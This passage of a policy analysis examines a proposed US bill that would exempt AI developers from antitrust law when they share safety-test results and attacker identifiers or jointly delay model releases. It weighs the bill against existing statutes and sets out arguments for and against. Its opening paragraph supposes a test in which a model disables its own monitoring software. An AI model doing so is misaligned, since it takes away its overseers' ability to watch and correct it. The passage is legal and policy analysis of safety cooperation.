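This list would cover findings that the 2015 law leaves out. A test showing that a model helps people make pathogens fits the second item, and a test showing that a model disables its own monitoring software fits the fourth. Developers would still have to rely on existing law to share information about more ordinary problems, such as a chatbot that invents facts or helps a fraudster write to pensioners.

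#### Exchanging information and assistance

Two or more companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without a contract or a filing. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a large developer could lend a start-up the computing power to run a safety test.

The sponsors copied part of the 2015 law's list of conduct that stays outside the exemption, including price fixing, boycotts and exchanges of prices or costs. They left out exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans, so developers would find it easier to defend sharing banned accounts or test results on unreleased models.

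The bill would also protect against claims under state antitrust law. The 2015 law does so only where state law is consistent with federal law, and a plaintiff could argue that a stricter state law is inconsistent. The sponsors added a clause that treats state laws as consistent unless they conflict with federal law, apparently to prevent that argument.

#### Agreeing to delay

A separate exemption covers agreements to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI. The companies must first send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

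They would not need the department's approval and could begin the delay as soon as they sent the notice. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. An agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, by contrast, needs findings by senior officials and lasts no more than five years before renewal.

The notice would also stay secret. The department could use it only to seek an injunction and could not release it under freedom-of-information law. Customers might never learn that several companies had delayed their models together. Under the NCRPA, by contrast, the government has to publish a notice of every venture that files.

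#### Proving an exclusive purpose

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk.

"Exclusive" is slightly looser here than in ordinary English, because the definition allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. Sharing a 20-page report on a biological test could still qualify if one sentence mentioned coding ability, but probably not if half the report compared the models' appeal to customers.

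Purpose is a question of fact, so a court often cannot decide it at the start of a case. The companies might have to hand over internal messages and have executives testify before they win. If they fail to prove their purpose, the bill does not reduce their damages, and a plaintiff who proves a violation could recover three times its loss. Companies whose work also qualifies under the NCRPA could notify the agencies as a precaution.

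#### Later use and injunctions

A company that receives information or assistance keeps the exemption only if it uses what it received for a covered security purpose and has reasonable internal controls against other uses, such as keeping reports away from sales staff. The wording removes the exemption from the recipient that breaks these rules, so a sender that acted honestly should keep its own.

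The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies cannot prove good faith and an exclusive purpose. The Attorney General could also do so by showing that the conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall, even if the companies meant well. Customers and the FTC could not use this second ground.

### Testing the bill on two cases

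#### Sharing attackers' identifiers

Suppose developer A finds 40 accounts that appear to be distilling its model for a Chinese company. It sends their email addresses, network addresses and typical prompts to developers B and C. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic found a much larger campaign of this kind, with roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

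A would have a strong defence, because the bill names distillation twice. A covered risk is a potential event, so A should not have to prove who controlled the accounts. It would need good reasons for its suspicion, such as payment records or network addresses that match an earlier campaign. If the accounts turned out to belong to an American start-up, A could still argue that it had acted in good faith on the evidence it had.

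If A knew from the beginning that the distiller was American, the exemption would be harder to use. The bill counts distillation as unauthorised access, but A would have to show that it created a substantial risk of one of the other listed harms, for example by giving someone a model that could design a biological weapon and lacked the original's safeguards. A could not use the exemption merely to stop a cheaper competitor.

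A promise by all three developers to close every account on the list would be riskier, because the exemption for exchanging information does not permit boycotts. They could notify the Justice Department first and try to use the delay exemption instead, arguing that a joint ban limits the "use" of AI. This argument has some support because the sponsors attached the ban on certain conduct only to the information exemption. But a court might decide that Congress meant to allow limits on models, not to let competitors choose their customers together.

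A wrongly listed customer would have little remedy under antitrust law if the developers proved their defence. The bill does not require a way to correct mistakes. Unlike the 2015 law, it also does not require the removal of irrelevant personal information. The developers could still face privacy claims, because the bill exempts them only from antitrust law.

#### Delaying a release by 60 days

Suppose three developers each have a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and all three plan to release their models on 1 March. They agree to give access only to trusted security teams until 30 April, so that the teams can repair important software first.

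Under current law, a court might well treat this agreement as illegal per se. The agreement concerns offensive cyber weapons, a risk the Schiff–Banks bill covers, so under the bill the developers could defend it if they had notified the Justice Department before starting. Their notice should name the models and the dates. If they later wanted to extend the delay to June, they should send another notice, because the first would not have described the longer delay.

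It is unclear whether the information exemption would cover developers who exchange launch dates before sending the notice. They could avoid the question by notifying the department of a proposed 60-day limit before discussing particular dates.

The developers could have difficulty proving their purpose. If a manager at developer B wrote that the delay would give B time to catch up with A, a plaintiff would present the message as proof that B had a commercial purpose. B could answer that a company can benefit from a delay without having agreed to it for that reason, but it would need evidence that the people who made the decision were worried about cyberattacks.

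If 10 million subscribers each lost $3 a month in value for two months, the outcome of that dispute could determine whether they recovered treble damages of $180 million on a $60 million loss, or nothing. Under the bill, the defence depends on each company's own actions, so B might lose it while A and C kept it.

The Attorney General might also argue that the delay made the world less safe. According to Just Security, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026. A 60-day delay is a substantial part of that gap. If a Chinese developer was about to release a similar model for free, the delay would leave companies outside the trusted group less time to test their systems against the American models first. The developers could reply that the delay also made their models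 harder to distil. A court would have to judge which effect was larger, probably with little evidence.

The agreement would not bind a fourth developer that wanted to launch on 10 March, and it would have no protection in Europe.

### Progress in Congress

Latta had already tried to add a version of the exemption to a larger House bill in June. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covered much the same risks but gave the Justice Department and the FTC more power. It required companies planning a delay to notify both agencies, and they would lose the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

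That version would have given developers much less certainty, because an agency could have removed their protection without first persuading a judge. The July bill leaves the decision to a court. It also expressly protects agreements to delay. The June amendment covered exchanges of information or assistance for the purpose of "coordinating strategies" to delay, so a plaintiff could have argued that the delay itself was unprotected.

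Supporters have also tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year but apparently lost it in later negotiations. Everett and Gold report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that by mid-September there was essentially no chance of Congress acting on AI before the November elections, though a few senators were still trying.

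Five Republicans and four Democrats had co-sponsored the House bill, H.R. 9914, by late July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page on a website that tracks science policy. AIP lists one co-sponsor for the Senate bill, S. 5105. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

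The Trump administration has criticised the companies' request for a broad exemption, but Just Security notes that in April the administration promised to help the private sector coordinate against distillation. That promise fits the bill's exemption for sharing information much better than its exemption for delays.

Congress is also considering extending the 2015 cybersecurity sharing law, but an extension alone would not cover biological test results or delays. The Schiff–Banks bill takes several definitions from the 2015 law, so a lapse could cause disputes about what the new exemption means.

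Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court has accepted that federal antitrust law does not prohibit restraints a state imposes. When private companies carry out the restraint, however, the state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise them. A state official who only received notices, as the Justice Department would under the bill, would probably not meet the supervision requirement. The companies would also need a state willing to review their decisions about some of the world's most advanced models.

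### Amending the NCRPA instead

According to an article in Lawfare, Congress could either amend an existing law or copy the cybersecurity exemption. The Schiff–Banks bill would copy the exemption. Felstead proposes amending the NCRPA to cover temporary safety pauses.

The NCRPA excludes agreements about members' own supply and production. Congress would have to make an exception before companies that paused development together could get the same benefits as other joint ventures.

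Those benefits might not be enough, because public safety does not count as a benefit under the rule of reason. The companies could escape the per se rule and still lose. An amendment would protect them much better if Congress also told courts to weigh the danger that the pause was meant to reduce.

Felstead's time limit would improve the bill by capping the harm to customers and making it easier to tell when companies had kept delaying for commercial reasons. If the amendment kept the NCRPA's notification process, the public would also learn that a joint project existed.

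The table compares the two existing laws with the bill as its sponsors introduced it.

| | NCRPA | 2015 cybersecurity sharing law | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Joint research, testing and production, and related exchanges of information | Exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, and help with threats | Exchanges of information and assistance on six AI risks; agreements to delay or limit AI |
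| Contract or notice | A contract for the rule of reason; a written agreement and a notification for the damages limit | Neither | Neither for exchanges; written notice to the Justice Department before a delay |
| Who must prove what | The plaintiff must first prove harm to competition | The law does not specify; companies would probably have to show that the exemption applies | Companies must prove good faith and an exclusive purpose |
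| Private suits | Possible, but for actual damages if the venture has notified | Fail if the exchange was exempt | Fail if the companies prove their defence; otherwise treble damages |
| Government suits | Possible, including prosecution | Fail if the exchange was exempt | Fail if the companies prove their defence, except that a court can stop conduct likely to increase the risks overall |

### The case for an exemption

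Supporters' best argument for the bill is that agency guidance cannot prevent private suits. The chatbot subscribers' suit makes that concern realistic, but the bill would not necessarily have helped the companies they sued. To qualify for its protection, those companies would have needed to notify the Justice Department of any agreement beforehand and identify a specific risk.

The bill would also let companies act quickly. A researcher could report a dangerous finding to a competitor within minutes, even if the two companies had never signed a contract. Companies that agreed to a delay could notify the department the same day, instead of waiting months for a business review letter.

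Some measures work only if competitors act together. Schnabel and Crane discuss limiting a new model to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese companies have to wait before they can distil it. If three American companies have similar models, a distiller needs access to only one of them, so a company that restricts its model alone loses customers without preventing much distillation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that distillation had helped reduce the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. This is a good argument for allowing some joint delays, though its strength depends on how much time a limited release would gain.

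Schnabel and Crane add that small developers have even fewer ways to cooperate safely than large ones. The bill would let a ten-person company receive a warning without joining the Forum or paying a lawyer to write a contract. It would help the company less in court, where the company would have to prove its good faith and show that it had internal controls. The bill also does not let a successful defendant recover its legal fees, whereas the NCRPA sometimes does.

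Google is the only leading AI developer on Senator Adam Schiff's office's list of the bill's supporters. The list also includes trade associations, the advocacy group Encode AI, and Schnabel and Crane's Law Reform Institute. The office's summary of the bill focuses on distillation. Its description of what companies could do includes sharing information and assistance but leaves out agreements to delay, the bill's most controversial provision.

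### The case against

Opponents fear that companies will use safety as an excuse to restrict competition. A developer behind its competitors might support a delay to gain time, and could always find a real danger to cite in the notice. Schnabel and Crane reply that the burden of proof, the internal controls, the notice and the power to seek injunctions make abuse "highly unlikely".

The burden of proof is a serious safeguard. The American carmakers accused in 1969, for example, would have struggled to meet it, because delaying a pollution-control device does not make cars less dangerous. But the reply overstates its case on delays. Because the notices would stay secret, customers would not know about the agreements and could not challenge them. Enforcement would depend heavily on whether the Justice Department had enough staff, technical knowledge and interest to question what companies told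 it. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a short public notice once a delay had begun, with the dangerous details removed.

Another objection is that an exemption would strengthen the largest companies. Singh gives the example in ProMarket of Google, which could use early access to a powerful model to repair its browser before competing browser makers can repair theirs. A limited release under the bill could multiply this effect, because the participating developers would decide together who counted as a trusted partner. Supporters answer that small developers could use the exemption too, but the bill does not require the companies in an exchange to admit anyone or even to warn outsiders.

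Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, makes a broader objection in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Teachout argues that companies can already share safety information without being allowed to collude, and that the threat of lawsuits deters investors from paying for dangerous products. If the largest developers could collude, Teachout warns, they might form a cartel powerful enough to escape that pressure. Teachout also wants state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to keep their powers, in case AI companies gain too much influence over federal regulators.

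The bill would not affect lawsuits over injuries and defective products, so it is narrower than the immunity Teachout describes. Teachout's last point applies more directly, because if the companies proved their defence, only the Attorney General could stop a delay that made the public less safe, and an Attorney General close to the industry might choose not to.

Other critics think guidance would be enough. Guidance could build on the existing routes that Miller describes and would be easier to correct than a statute. This view is persuasive for jailbreaks, which developers already exchange under current law. It is less persuasive for a joint delay, because the agencies cannot require a court to ignore the per se rule when a customer sues.

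### What the Chamber's experts thought

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on how the law should treat AI companies that agree safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance from the agencies.

The respondents gave different reasons. One thought a standards organisation might deal with safety under existing law. Another preferred regulation that set rules for AI developers in advance. A third said the normal principles would work, but that a business review letter could help. The same respondent doubted whether today's agencies would handle the matter well. A respondent who favoured guidance warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".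 At least one was open to an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without clear rules would create a slippery slope.

The answers are useful mainly for these arguments. The Chamber chose the panel, and it does not name the experts it quotes. It also does not say how many replied, so readers cannot tell how many people "most" means. One of the two positions it offered combined an exemption with guidance, which made it harder to separate support for an exemption from support for guidance.

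The experts were asked about slowing down, not about whether companies should have an exemption for exchanging test results or attackers' identifiers. Their opposition therefore counts much more against the Schiff–Banks bill's exemption for delays than against its exemption for sharing information. Congress could pass the information exemption alone.

Hanley and Rao propose structured safety talks as an alternative to an exemption. The talks could exclude prices and launch plans, and would place little burden on the companies. But they could not protect companies that used them to agree to delay launches.
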